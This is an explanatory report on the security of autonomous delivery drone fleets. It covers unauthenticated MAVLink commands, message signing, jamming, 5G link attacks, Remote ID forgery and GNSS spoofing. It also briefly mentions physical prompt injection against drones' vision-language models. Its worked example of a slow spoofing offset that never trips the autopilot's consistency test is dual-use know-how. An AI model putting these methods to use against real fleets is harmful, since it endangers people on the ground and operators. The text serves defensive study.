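# Security risks of autonomous commercial drone fleets in low-altitude airspace

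## What commercial drone fleets are and how autonomy adds ways to attack them

A commercial drone fleet is a group of uncrewed aircraft that a company flies for paid work, such as carrying parcels, inspecting power lines or spraying crops. In the early years, a person with a handset flew each aircraft within sight. Software now does the flying in a growing number of fleets, and the people responsible sit in a control room that may be many kilometres away. Regulators call this beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight, because nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly. The weaknesses in radio links and satellite navigation long predate drone delivery. Autonomy adds new ones because the software acts on camera images, map data and network messages that a human pilot would once have judged first.

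### The low-altitude economy and its size

The business around such fleets is usually called the "low-altitude economy", a term from Chinese policy for commercial activity using drones and other aircraft in the airspace near the ground. The term first appeared in a national transport blueprint in 2021, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and was included in the government's work report in 2024. In Chinese usage, it generally covers activity up to 1,000 metres and includes electric air taxis as well as drones. China's revised Civil Aviation Law, in force since 1 July 2026, is the first national statute to contain the term, according to the state news agency Xinhua's bulletin *【低空经济动态观察】第一期* (新华网, 2026). The law's new airspace classes cover the lowest 300 metres.

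China had 3.29 million registered drones at the end of 2025, up from 1.27 million in 2023. By the middle of 2026 the official count had passed 4.788 million, according to *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 on the aviation regulator's mid-year meeting. This increase of about 1.5 million in six months probably overstates the growth in flying. Drones flew 26.4 million hours in the half-year, only 8 percent more than a year earlier, and since May 2026 a national standard has required owners to register drones before activating them. Estimates of the sector's economic size are even less reliable. China's regulator projects growth from 1.5 trillion yuan in 2025 to 3.5 trillion yuan ($498 billion, by China Daily's conversion) in 2035. CCID, a state-linked consultancy, put the 2023 total at 506 billion yuan. The two bodies probably count different things,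 since otherwise the sector would have tripled in two years.

Delivery is a small but fast-growing part of this. Shenzhen, the southern city where much of the industry is based, had opened 310 drone logistics routes and built more than 1,200 take-off and landing sites by February 2026, according to official figures from Shenzhen Government Online. *How drones are reshaping China's low-altitude economy* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan, the food-delivery company with the best-known drone service, had reached over 780,000 orders across four cities by late 2025. The Xinhua bulletin reports over 1.4 million Meituan delivery flights in Shenzhen a year later, a count of flights rather than orders. Neither names its source, which is presumably the company. One industry expert told 经济参考报, a state economic newspaper, that many uses are still at the pilot stage and some way from stable earnings (*法治护航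 低空经济步入发展新阶段*, 2026).

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 424,516 active commercial drones under 55 pounds at the end of 2025 and forecasts 540,845 by 2030. Some of these do no commercial work. In the agency's 2025 survey, 26.7 percent of the commercial registrants who responded flew only for recreation. Fleets also tend to be small. Operators that fly commercially and have more than two registered aircraft had an average of 6.6 in use.

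The American delivery figures come from the companies themselves. In *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, an article on Amazon's news site, Greenawalt (2026) claims that Amazon has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone so far in 2026, from 11 sites. Amazon aims to serve nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, about six times the present number. In August, Uber and the drone company Zipline announced a target of one million deliveries a day, as Chen (2026) reports in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*.

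### One delivery, part by part

A hypothetical fleet of 200 identical delivery drones serves one city, with ten supervisors on duty in a control room. When a customer orders a box of medicine, the order goes to the fleet platform, the server software that tracks every aircraft, battery and parcel. The platform picks a drone, plans a route and submits it to UAS traffic management (UTM), the networked services that plan, track and separate drone flights. UTM checks the route against other operators' plans and closed airspace, then accepts it or sends it back for changes.

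The drone sits in a docking station, a weatherproof housing that charges it between flights and has its own small computer and network connection. Once the station reports that the battery is full and the parcel is loaded, the platform sends the route over the command link, the radio or cellular connection that carries instructions to the drone and status back. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), short-range links mostly use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, and more advanced systems use 4G or 5G networks for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

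Two onboard computers handle the delivery flight, and a human supervisor intervenes only if something goes wrong. The flight controller keeps the drone stable and carries out the mission, using gyroscopes and accelerometers to sense rotation and acceleration, a barometer to measure height, and a satellite positioning (GNSS) receiver that uses GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and similar systems. The companion computer handles heavier work such as vision and planning. It searches the camera images for wires, cranes and other aircraft and sends a corrected path to the flight controller. Throughout the flight, the drone broadcasts its identity and position, as Remote ID rules require. At the customer's garden, the companion computer checks that the ground is clear, and the drone lowers the parcel and flies home. The docking station then collects the drone's flight logs and may install a software update.

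Underneath all this runs a cycle that the flight controller typically repeats hundreds of times a second: sense, estimate, decide, act. The estimating step matters most for security. No sensor is exact, so the software predicts where the drone should be by now and then moves that prediction part of the way towards each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the software gives the sensor. Suppose the prediction puts the drone exactly on its route, the satellite receiver puts it 4 metres to the right, and K is 0.25. The new estimate is 1 metre to the right, so the flight controller steers the drone 1 metre left. This brings the drone closer to its route if the reading was true, but takes it off the route if the reading was false. If the false offset persists and no other sensor contradicts it,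 the estimate keeps moving towards it until the drone is flying 4 metres left of its route. The drone's status messages will still show it on course, because the flight controller uses the estimate both to steer and to report its position.

Some of this cycle can run on the ground. In *Toward Low-Altitude Embodied Intelligence*, Luo, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which the drone handles urgent obstacle avoidance, a nearby "edge" server does jobs such as detailed mapping, and a cloud platform plans over longer periods and coordinates many aircraft. Weight and battery limits prevent a small drone from carrying enough computing power for everything, which pushes designers to move some of the work off the aircraft. The radio link then becomes part of the control cycle, and Luo and colleagues warn that a delayed or misread command from the ground can lead to catastrophic failure.

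### The attack surface and who might use it

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it data, read data from it or change it. For the medicine delivery, these include the ordering system, the route and map data, the traffic service's replies, the command link, the satellite signals, the cameras, the docking station and the developers who write the software updates.

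Two surveys from January 2026, by largely the same team, try to classify these threats. Sharifi and colleagues start with the traditional aviation functions of communication, navigation and surveillance, add perception and software, and arrive at four categories: communication (including Remote ID and the links to traffic services), navigation, perception, and system and software. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) covers air taxis and is more detailed, matching twelve subsystems with their threats and defences. Three of the twelve (air-traffic voice radio, airliner-style collision alerts and pilots' tablets) assume a crew or a much larger aircraft. The other nine apply to a delivery drone in some form. They include ADS-B, the position broadcast of crewed aircraft, which a drone may well receive in order to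 keep clear of them.

Neither scheme has a separate category for learned decision-making. It needs one, because a planner that chooses a bad route from good information has a different fault from a camera system that misses a wire, and so needs a different defence. Dividing a fleet by what an attacker would have to corrupt gives six layers: links, position sensing, flight software, camera perception, decision-making and shared platforms.

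Attackers differ mainly in the access they need and in how many aircraft they can affect at once.

| Attacker | What they need | What they can reach | Aircraft affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander with an object | A spot near the route, and something to show the camera | Cameras and the software that interprets them | Those that pass the spot |
| Radio attacker | A transmitter within range | Command link, satellite positioning, Remote ID | Those within range |
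| Network intruder | A stolen password or a software flaw | Fleet platform, docking stations, traffic services | Possibly the whole fleet |
| Supplier, or someone inside one | A place in the chain that makes parts or code | Components, updates, trained vision models | Every aircraft with that part |
| State service | Money, staff, legal power over companies | Any of the above, in combination | Possibly several fleets |

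The two basic radio attacks are jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which sends a false one that the receiver accepts. The bystander is the least familiar kind of attacker, because showing things to a drone's camera achieved little when a human pilot was watching the picture. It can achieve more when software interprets the images. On a drone with a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), even written words in the scene may work as an instruction, an attack known as physical prompt injection.

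### What autonomy changes

There are three reasons to think autonomy makes a fleet easier to attack: more inputs can change the flight, there is no longer a person who would notice an error, and every aircraft runs the same software.

On a hand-flown drone, the camera picture goes to a pilot, so a strange poster on a rooftop can affect the flight only if the pilot reacts to it. On an autonomous drone, the picture goes to a vision model, the model's output goes to the planner, and the planner moves the aircraft. Map data, the traffic service's notices of closed airspace, and the position broadcasts of other aircraft can also change the flight without a person's approval. Commercial services already fly this way. Amazon's marketing says its detect-and-avoid system lets the drones "independently monitor airspace and make real-time safety decisions". An attacker could in principle manipulate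 the inputs to such a system to trigger an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre.

These risks would matter less if people were watching the drones closely. A pending US rule on BVLOS flight would move responsibility from individual pilots to operating companies. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that these companies would employ supervisors for overall safety and coordinators to monitor flights. The more aircraft each person has, the less closely they can watch each one. In the hypothetical fleet, ten supervisors share 200 drones, or twenty each. When the whole fleet is in the air, each drone gets three seconds of attention a minute, or one minute in a twenty-minute flight. If a supervisor checks the drones in turn, each one goes unwatched for 57 seconds at a stretch and, at 15 metres a second, travels 855 metres in that time.

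Suppose a drone lurches off course and the supervisor's screen shows it for ten seconds. If the supervisor checks each drone for three seconds once a minute, the chance of looking while the lurch is visible is (10 + 3)/60, or about 22 percent. With only half the fleet flying, the supervisor checks each drone every 30 seconds, and the chance rises to 43 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the supervisor never gets tired or distracted and recognises trouble on sight.

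Supervisors rely on control-room software that raises an alarm when a drone strays from its route or loses height. This works well for ordinary faults but less well against an attacker, because the alarm depends on what the drone reports. The drone in the earlier example raises no alarm because it reports a perfect flight while 4 metres off its route. A pilot standing in the field might have seen it drift once the error grew larger. To recover that check, the operator needs a source of information that the attacker has not also corrupted, such as a second kind of sensor or a radar on the ground.

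When the drones in a fleet all run the same software, a trick that fools one can fool them all. If a trick would fool one human pilot in a hundred, and 200 pilots err independently, about two will fall for it, with less than one chance in 10,000 that ten or more do. If a trick has a 1 percent chance of fooling a program that runs on 200 drones, the expected number of failures is still two, but there is a 99 percent chance that none fail and a 1 percent chance that all 200 do. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units at once because they share a component. Real drones see the same object from different angles and in different light, so their failures would not be perfectly correlated. But an attacker who gets a copy of the software can keep trying tricks until one works, so the low odds of any single trick working no longer protect the fleet.

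A fleet-wide failure also overwhelms the supervisors. If all 200 drones raise an alarm at once and each alarm takes one supervisor two minutes to resolve, ten supervisors need 40 minutes to handle them all. After 20 minutes, the length of a whole delivery flight, half the drones have landed, crashed or carried on without help.

Sharing of this kind is normal in the industry, and often deliberate. Wuhan's city-wide inspection network, which 杨 describes, uses one cloud control platform and one library of AI algorithms for all its tasks. Hardware is shared too. According to the FAA, most American drone makers still depend on Chinese supply chains for parts that include flight controllers, and China holds roughly 90 percent of the world commercial market. China's own dependence on imports is harder to judge. According to a Shanghai university report that 杨 cites, the country still imports most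 of its flight control systems and main control chips, but experts in 经济参考报 list flight control among its mature industries. Uniformity has a security benefit because a single update can repair every aircraft overnight, though an intruder could use the same update channel just as effectively.

Autonomy also reduces some exposure. A drone that needs constant instructions stops being useful when someone jams its command link. Depending on its settings, it will hover, return to its starting point or make a forced landing. Sharifi and colleagues cite demonstrations in which modest interference was enough to trigger such responses in commercial drones. A drone that carries its route on board and can avoid obstacles by itself does not need to stop, which is a real gain for an operator whose main worry is a person with a cheap jammer.

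The size of the gain depends on where the software runs and what else it needs. If the drone relies on an edge server for some of its computing, as in the design of Luo and colleagues, jamming the link still degrades the flight. Even a drone that does all its computing on board needs to determine its position. Sharifi and colleagues report that most small drones navigate only by GPS, both to follow a route and to return home. Jamming the satellite signals can therefore interrupt a flight that would have survived the loss of its command link. The link is also the supervisors' only way to intervene, so if a drone has accepted a false position and keeps flying after the link drops, nobody in the control room can call it back.

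## Command links and broadcast identification

A drone's command link is meant only for its operator, and its Remote ID broadcast is for anyone nearby with a receiver. Under both the most common open-source command protocol and the Remote ID standard, the receiver cannot check who sent a message unless someone adds an optional protection.

### From the control room to the motors

To send a command over direct radio, the control-room software packs an instruction, such as a new destination, into a message in MAVLink, the protocol that major open-source autopilots use to exchange commands and status. A radio modem transmits the message, and a receiver on the drone passes it to the flight controller. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane et al., 2026) traces the rest of the path through ArduPilot, one of the two dominant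 open-source autopilots, along with PX4. ArduPilot turns the command into a target position, then a velocity, a tilt angle, a rotation rate and finally motor power. Controllers of this kind treat commands as trustworthy, so any check on the sender has to come before these steps.

Over a 4G or 5G network, the command travels as ordinary internet traffic. It passes through the mobile operator's core network, the central computers that route data and track each device, to a base station that transmits it to a modem on the drone. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's encryption covers only the radio link between the base station and the drone. The message is readable inside the base station unless the drone operator adds its own encryption.

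A secure link needs confidentiality, authentication and availability. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the messages, which for a medicine delivery include the route to the customer's garden. Authentication means that the drone can verify who sent a command and that nobody has altered it. Availability means that the command arrives in time. A link can have any one of these without the others. For example, a jammer can block an encrypted link, and a message that outsiders can read may still be impossible to forge. Flying makes all three harder to achieve. *Secure Physical Layer Communications for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) attributes the exposure of aerial links to the broadcast nature of radio and to the clear line of sight between a drone and the ground, which helps eavesdroppers and jammers as much as it helps the operator.

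### CVE-2026-1579

MAVLink's lack of authentication became an officially catalogued vulnerability on 31 March 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described it in the advisory *PX4 Autopilot* (2026), after a report from Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation. The CVE Program's international catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-1579, *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026).

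MAVLink does not require authentication by default, so anyone who can reach a drone's MAVLink interface, by radio, network or cable, can command the aircraft. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an intruder can replace the mission, change flight settings, delete files, start or stop the motors, or trigger the function that deliberately ends a flight with a crash. The intruder can also cause an emergency landing by sending a false battery report, or open a command shell with direct access to the flight controller's operating system. Ground stations normally use all of these functions, and without authentication the drone cannot distinguish a ground station from any other sender.

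The vulnerability is rated 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 9.3 under version 4.0, both critical. The scores are high because the attack works over a network, is simple, and requires neither a password nor a mistake by the victim. They do not measure how easily an outsider can reach a particular fleet's interface. Access may be very easy over an open radio link and very hard behind a well-run private network.

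When CISA published the advisory, it knew of no public exploitation, and the exploitation status recorded that day was "none". By 19 October 2026, the copy of the CVE Program record in a European database also included an exploit-prediction score of about 0.9 percent, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Neither the status nor the score is very reassuring because, as Sharifi and colleagues note, attacks on small drones rarely reach the public databases.

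The only affected version listed in the record is "v1.16.0 SITL", a build that runs PX4 in simulation. Other versions may also be exposed, because the flaw lies in a default setting that also appears in PX4's guide for version 1.17. The project calls this default intentional for development and testing, so no patch removes the problem. The remedy is to turn on message signing for every link other than USB. CISA also advises operators to keep control systems off the public internet, put them behind firewalls and use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, for remote access. The PX4 project says the company that builds the drone system is responsible for all of these measures.

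### How message signing works

Signing relies on a 32-byte secret key that the ground station and the drone both hold. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies that the sender attaches 13 bytes to each message: one for the link's number, six for a timestamp and six for the signature itself. The sender computes the signature as follows:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + link number + timestamp)

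SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length string and that nobody can feasibly reverse. The drone repeats the sender's calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. An attacker who changes even one digit of a destination cannot compute the matching signature without the key. A random guess has one chance in about 280 trillion of being right, so an attacker sending 1,000 forgeries a second would need about 8,900 years on average. However, MAVLink lets operators derive the key from a typed passphrase, which may make the key easier to guess than the signature. An eavesdropper could then record one signed message and test likely passphrases against it for as long as needed, a risk that a randomly generated key removes.

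The timestamp stops an attacker from replaying a recorded command. It has to increase with every message on a link, and the drone rejects anything older than the last message or more than a minute behind its own clock. But PX4 saves the current timestamp only when someone installs a key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people just pull the battery. After a restart, the saved value may be months old, and the drone could in principle accept an old recording until it learns the correct time.

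Signed messages remain readable, and signing offers no protection once someone has stolen the key. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the key is stored in a file on the drone's memory card, and every device that holds it can sign as any other device. If all 200 drones in the hypothetical delivery fleet shared one key, a thief who took the card from a single crashed drone could forge commands to the other 199. PX4 does not replace keys automatically and refuses to change them while a drone's motors are armed, so the operator would have to land the whole fleet to replace the stolen key. If each drone had its own key, the stolen one would work only for the crashed drone.

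Some messages also bypass the check. PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats, which announce that a device is present, and unsigned reports on radio quality. On a link set up for a traffic receiver, it also accepts unsigned reports of nearby aircraft, because such receivers generally cannot sign. An attacker with access to that link could report a fake aircraft for the drone to avoid. Nobody has audited PX4's implementation of signing. Until an operator installs the first key, anyone who reaches the link can install one and lock the operator out.

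### Why operators leave signing off

The simplest reason message signing goes unused is that drones arrive with it turned off. For years PX4 users had little choice, because the software did not include it. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, a user named John asked whether signing would ever be added, since a proposed version had been waiting since 2021. The reply recommended encrypting the connection instead.

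Sharifi and colleagues attribute the low uptake of signing to hardware and performance limits. This explanation is weak for 5G links. Sonaglio and colleagues compared three five-minute runs with signing and three without, and commands took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive in both cases. The explanation is more convincing for slow radios. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) reports that MAVLink radios typically carry between 19.2 and 250 kilobits a second. If a drone exchanges 50 messages a second, the 13 bytes that signing adds to each message take up 27 percent of the slowest link's capacity but only 2 percent of the fastest's.

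Day-to-day inconvenience probably matters more than speed. Every camera mount and companion computer that exchanges messages with the flight controller needs the same key, and an operator who loses it must open the drone or reprogram it by cable. The clocks must also agree. When Sonaglio and colleagues set the ground station's clock to 2020, the drone rejected its genuine commands. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* describes a setup in which a USB connection works without the key and lets the user erase it. This makes recovery easier for the owner, but anyone else who can plug in a cable can also erase the key.

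Encrypting the whole link is often the better choice. A VPN or a radio with authenticated encryption encrypts and authenticates all traffic using widely reviewed methods. However, the encryption must be strong. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took control of a drone through a Wi-Fi link that used WEP, an obsolete and easily broken scheme. Some common MAVLink radios offer sound encryption but use one unchanging key for every radio in the network, which recreates the stolen-key problem.

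### Jamming and the advantage of being close

Signatures and encryption do not help if jamming blocks the message. Sharifi and colleagues distinguish five types of jammer, which differ in how much power they need and how easy they are to detect.

| Type | What the jammer does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or barrage | Fills the channel with noise all the time | Continuous loss of the link, at a high cost in power |
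| Sweep or tone | Moves interference across the band, or holds it on particular frequencies | Repeated short interruptions |
| Reactive | Transmits only when it detects a message | Heavy losses with little transmission, so it is harder to find |
| Deceptive | Imitates valid messages or control signals | Confusion between the two ends, or an attempted takeover |
| Adaptive | Learns the link's pattern and follows it | Efficient disruption at low power |

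Deceptive jamming overlaps with forgery, so authentication does help against attempts to take control. It does not stop false messages from occupying the channel.

A jammer does not need a powerful transmitter if it is close to the drone. In free space, a signal spreads over a growing sphere, and its strength falls with the square of the distance:

received power ∝ transmitted power / distance²

Suppose the operator's controller is 5 kilometres from the drone, a jammer is 500 metres from it, and the two have identical transmitters and antennas. The ratio of their signals at the drone is:

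jammer / controller = (5,000 / 500)² = 100

In free space, a jammer 500 metres from a drone delivers a signal a hundred times stronger than that of an equally powerful controller 5 kilometres away. A jammer at that distance would need only one hundredth of the controller's power to match its signal. With equal power, the jammer can match the controller from anywhere that is at least as close to the drone as the controller is. Flight beyond visual line of sight therefore gives an attacker far more places to stand, because the controller is farther away. In cities, buildings may weaken either signal.

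Most defences are designed to make the jammer waste power. With frequency hopping, the controller and drone switch channels rapidly in a secret shared order. If they use 50 channels and the jammer has to cover all of them at once, only one fiftieth of its power falls on the channel in use, and its hundredfold advantage shrinks to twofold. An adaptive jammer that follows the hops regains the full advantage. Sharifi and colleagues consider hopping and similar spreading methods highly suitable for small drones because they are light and cheap. Antenna arrays that block signals from the jammer's direction work well in principle, but they are too heavy and use too much power for most small aircraft.

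An operator can also shorten the link by adding a second ground station halfway along the route. With that station 2.5 kilometres from the drone, the jammer's advantage falls from 100 to 25. A backup link on a different band or network forces the attacker to jam both. If every link fails, what the drone does depends on its failsafe settings.

### Command links over mobile networks

A mobile network already has transmitters all over a city, so the last hop to the drone is usually much shorter than a direct link to the control room. But operators built these networks for people on the ground. Liang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *UAV Control and Communication Enabled Low-Altitude Economy*, explain that base station antennas tilt downwards, which leaves gaps in coverage at flying height. A drone with a clear view may also pick up signals from dozens of base stations, which interfere with each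 other and cause the connection to switch repeatedly between stations. The command delay that a fleet can tolerate depends on its work, and Liang and colleagues give limits of one second for routine monitoring and 40 milliseconds for emergency rescue.

Sonaglio and colleagues tested what an attacker could do while the network still showed the drone as connected. They sent MAVLink traffic through a software model of a 5G network and checked some of their assumptions on a commercial Nokia core. The Nokia core's default configuration placed three test devices in the same "slice", a logical partition of the network, where they could contact one another directly. When one device sent unwanted traffic to the port that carried the drone's commands, 12 of 210 commands failed to arrive. The median round trip was 25 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent took 600 milliseconds or more, long enough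 for a drone flying at 15 metres a second to travel 9 metres. Traffic reflected from a device on the core's side of the network stopped 34 of 209 commands from arriving, and a control-room display of average delay would have shown little of the disruption in either test.

In the software model, separate network slices stopped the direct attack and traffic filters stopped the reflected one, with no measurable added delay. A fleet operator can ask its mobile provider for both.

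The same team also used access from inside the open-source core network to crash two of its control functions. A drone that then moved from one base station to another could not restore its data connection, and its failsafe ended the mission. This attack requires a serious breach of the network, and the software's maintainers have since repaired the faults. Even so, a failure in the core could cut off every drone that changes base stations at the time, a risk that direct radio avoids because it does not depend on a core network.

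An attacker can intercept commands at the base station, where the radio encryption ends. In their last experiment, Sonaglio and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the base station serving the ground station, and they rewrote the navigation commands passing through it. The drone flew where the attacker wanted while the ground station showed a normal session. Encrypting the connection between the base station and the core did not help, because the attacker altered the commands before that encryption began. MAVLink signing blocked every altered command, but the attacker could still have read the commands, which only encryption from the ground station to the drone would prevent. The team does not claim that taking over a base station is easy, and its test used simulated radio. Still, the result is a clear reason for operators not to treat the mobile provider's security as a substitute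 for their own.

### Remote ID: an open broadcast that anyone can forge

Remote ID is mandatory in the United States and the European Union. Under the main technical standard, a drone sends its messages at least once a second over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), the FAA requires the messages to include a serial number or session ID; the drone's position, altitude and velocity; the control station's position and altitude; the time; and any emergency status.

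Keeping identification broadcasts open lets a police officer or another drone operator identify an aircraft without a key or an account. Small drones that lack sensors for detecting other aircraft can also use the broadcasts to avoid collisions. However, open broadcasts reduce privacy, because a stranger can follow a drone and find the person controlling it. Sharifi and colleagues review proposals that reduce this exposure, including one that lets only authorised receivers read the pilot's location and another that replaces identities with anonymous ones. None of these proposals is part of the regulations, and an observer can often still link a hidden identity to a drone by watching where it flies.

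Forgery is a separate problem that can be solved without making the broadcasts secret. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *TBRD*, note that US rules do not require authentication of Remote ID messages. Someone could record a delivery drone's broadcasts and replay them beside a stadium during a flight ban, making the drone's law-abiding operator appear to have broken it. A smuggler's drone could use a copied identity to look legitimate near a prison. False broadcasts could also disrupt real flights if other drones rely on them to avoid collisions.

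The technical standard includes optional digital signatures, but an observer needs an internet connection to check them. The signatures are also large for small devices and slow to produce. In tests by Veara and colleagues, signing took 1.2 seconds, but the broadcast must go out every second. Their alternative uses a chain of keys. Before the flight, the pilot's phone generates a final key and applies a one-way function repeatedly to produce the earlier ones: K₃ gives K₂, K₂ gives K₁, and K₁ gives K₀. The pilot registers K₀ with a trusted service and loads the other keys onto the drone. The drone authenticates each message with the current key, then reveals that key once it is no longer in use. An observer who receives K₂ can apply the function twice to confirm that the result is K₀, then use K₂ to check the earlier message. A forger cannot work out K₃ from K₂, and so cannot authenticate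 new messages while K₃ is in use.

This method cut the signing time to 10 milliseconds and halved the added data. Observers must wait for the next key before they can trust a message, which is acceptable for an investigation but less so for avoiding a collision. They can collect messages offline but must eventually contact the trusted service to confirm K₀.

A drone with a genuine key can sign a false position as easily as a true one, as Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*. They propose checking the claimed position against the signal strength measured at several receivers. If the drone is where it claims to be, the strength in decibels should fall along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of each receiver's distance from the claimed position. If the claim is false,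 the points deviate from the line. The method works without knowing the drone's transmitting power, but it needs at least four receivers if the drone is hovering.

A larger falsification of a drone's position is not always easier to detect. Suppose receivers stand in a ring with a radius of 600 metres and a drone near its centre claims to be 60 kilometres away. The claimed distances to the receivers then differ by no more than 2 percent. Because the drone's power and the rate at which its signal fades are both unknown, unrealistic values for them in the fit can hide much of the mismatch. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in some directions every sufficiently large falsification may escape detection. A simple range check would reject 60 kilometres for a Bluetooth signal, so the harder cases are probably claims a few kilometres out. Longer observation, better-placed receivers and a required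 statement of transmitting power would all reduce this weakness. The team has tested the method only in simulation, and it assumes that the attacker does not vary the transmitting power.

Checks of this kind could also expose a drone that is unintentionally broadcasting the wrong position. The position in a Remote ID message normally comes from the drone's own satellite navigation receiver, so a drone that accepts a spoofed satellite signal will broadcast a false position with a valid signature.

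## Position and motion sensing

A genuine, signed command can still send a drone to the wrong place if the flight controller has the drone's position wrong. No single instrument measures position reliably. Satellite fixes are noisy, but their errors do not build up, while motion sensors give smooth readings that drift over time, so the flight controller combines them. It can also check one sensor against another, and the success of many attacks on position sensing depends on that check.

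### How a drone estimates its position

A satellite receiver times the signals from several satellites and converts each travel time into a distance. Each signal also carries a navigation message that gives the satellite's orbit and clock time. Four satellites are enough to calculate a position and correct the receiver's clock. The PX4 autopilot receives about ten position fixes a second by default, according to Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*.

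Between fixes, the flight controller relies on its inertial sensors, the accelerometers and gyroscopes. It adds up the measured acceleration once to get velocity and again to get position, so a small constant error grows quickly:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

If an accelerometer reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position is off by a quarter of a millimetre after a tenth of a second, 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Inertial sensors alone can therefore guide a small drone for only seconds or minutes, depending on the sensors' quality, as Sharifi and colleagues note.

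The usual way to combine the two is a Kalman filter, which sets the weight K in the estimating step according to how uncertain each source is:

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + fix variance)

Variance is the square of the typical error. If the prediction has a variance of 1 square metre and the satellite fix has a variance of 3 square metres, K is 0.25.

Some drones also navigate with a laser scanner (lidar) or their cameras. A lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses to build a cloud of points. Software then shifts and rotates each new cloud until it fits the previous ones, and the shift shows how far the drone has moved. Building a map while locating the vehicle on it is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Cameras can do the same by tracking visual features. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe both as promising where satellite signals are weak, for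 example among tall buildings.

### The consistency test

Before using a fix, the flight controller compares it with the position it predicted. Some disagreement is normal, so the software scales the gap by its expected spread, which is the square root of the two variances added together. In simplified form:

test ratio = gap between measured and predicted position / (threshold × expected spread)

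PX4 ignores a fix if the ratio exceeds 1, and it treats a long run of rejected fixes as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor.

With the variances above, the expected spread is √(1 + 3) = 2 metres. Suppose one fix arrives each second and the threshold is five spreads, so the software accepts gaps of up to 10 metres. If a spoofer suddenly shifts the reported position 20 metres to the right, the ratio is 20/10 = 2, and the flight controller rejects the fix.

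A second spoofer wants the same 20 metres but adds only 0.2 metres each second. Leaving out random noise, the result is:

| Time | False offset | Gap | Test ratio | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2 m | 0.20 m | 0.02 | 0.05 m |
| 10 seconds | 2 m | 0.75 m | 0.08 | 1.4 m |
| 100 seconds | 20 m | 0.80 m | 0.08 | 19.4 m |

The gap stops growing at 0.8 metres because the filter then corrects its estimate by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres a second, as fast as the offset grows. After 100 seconds the drone is more than 19 metres off its route, and the test has never come close to raising an alarm. A geofence that uses the same estimate would be wrong by the same amount.

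Simulations with real autopilot software show the same weakness. Jung and colleagues shifted PX4's position estimate by about 1 metre a second while the test ratio stayed below 1. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) moved eight simulated ArduPilot drones about 10 metres with an offset that grew by 20 centimetres a second. No built-in alarm went off on any drone in 20 runs, though abruptly ending the spoofing did trigger the check in a separate single-drone run. The cause is general. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) uses the largest estimation error and the largest disturbance in the satellite signal to derive a limit on the gap, so an attacker who keeps both small at each step can pass the test.

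A false position can also defeat obstacle avoidance. In another simulator, Jung and colleagues gave a learned navigation system a position offset that grew by 1 metre per second. The drone flew into an obstacle 100 metres away, even though its depth images were unaltered. The team did not connect this system to PX4, so it has not shown the attack working end to end.

### Catching a slow offset

A single gap of 0.8 metres is weak evidence when the normal spread is 2 metres. The gaps in the example are stronger evidence together because they are all in the same direction, whereas random gaps average out to about zero over time. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 gaps has a spread of only 2/√100 = 0.2 metres, and an average of 0.8 metres is four times that. Real satellite errors often persist for minutes, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

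Park and Yoo tested a longer check of this kind on recorded gaps from the simulated autopilots. It caught all 20 attacks at each speed they tried, from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights, but ten flights are too few to show how often false alarms would interrupt a working fleet's deliveries. Other detectors look for the moment when a pattern changes. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, applied this method to the outputs of a learned flight-planning system and detected slow spoofing more accurately than conventional detectors.

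An independent source of position makes false satellite fixes much easier to detect. The filter keeps correcting the inertial prediction towards the false fixes, so the gap between them in the example never exceeds 0.8 metres. A camera that recognises a surveyed landmark gets its position without the satellites, so the gap between its position and the satellite fixes grows to the full 20 metres. The camera also gives the drone its true position, which an alarm alone cannot do.

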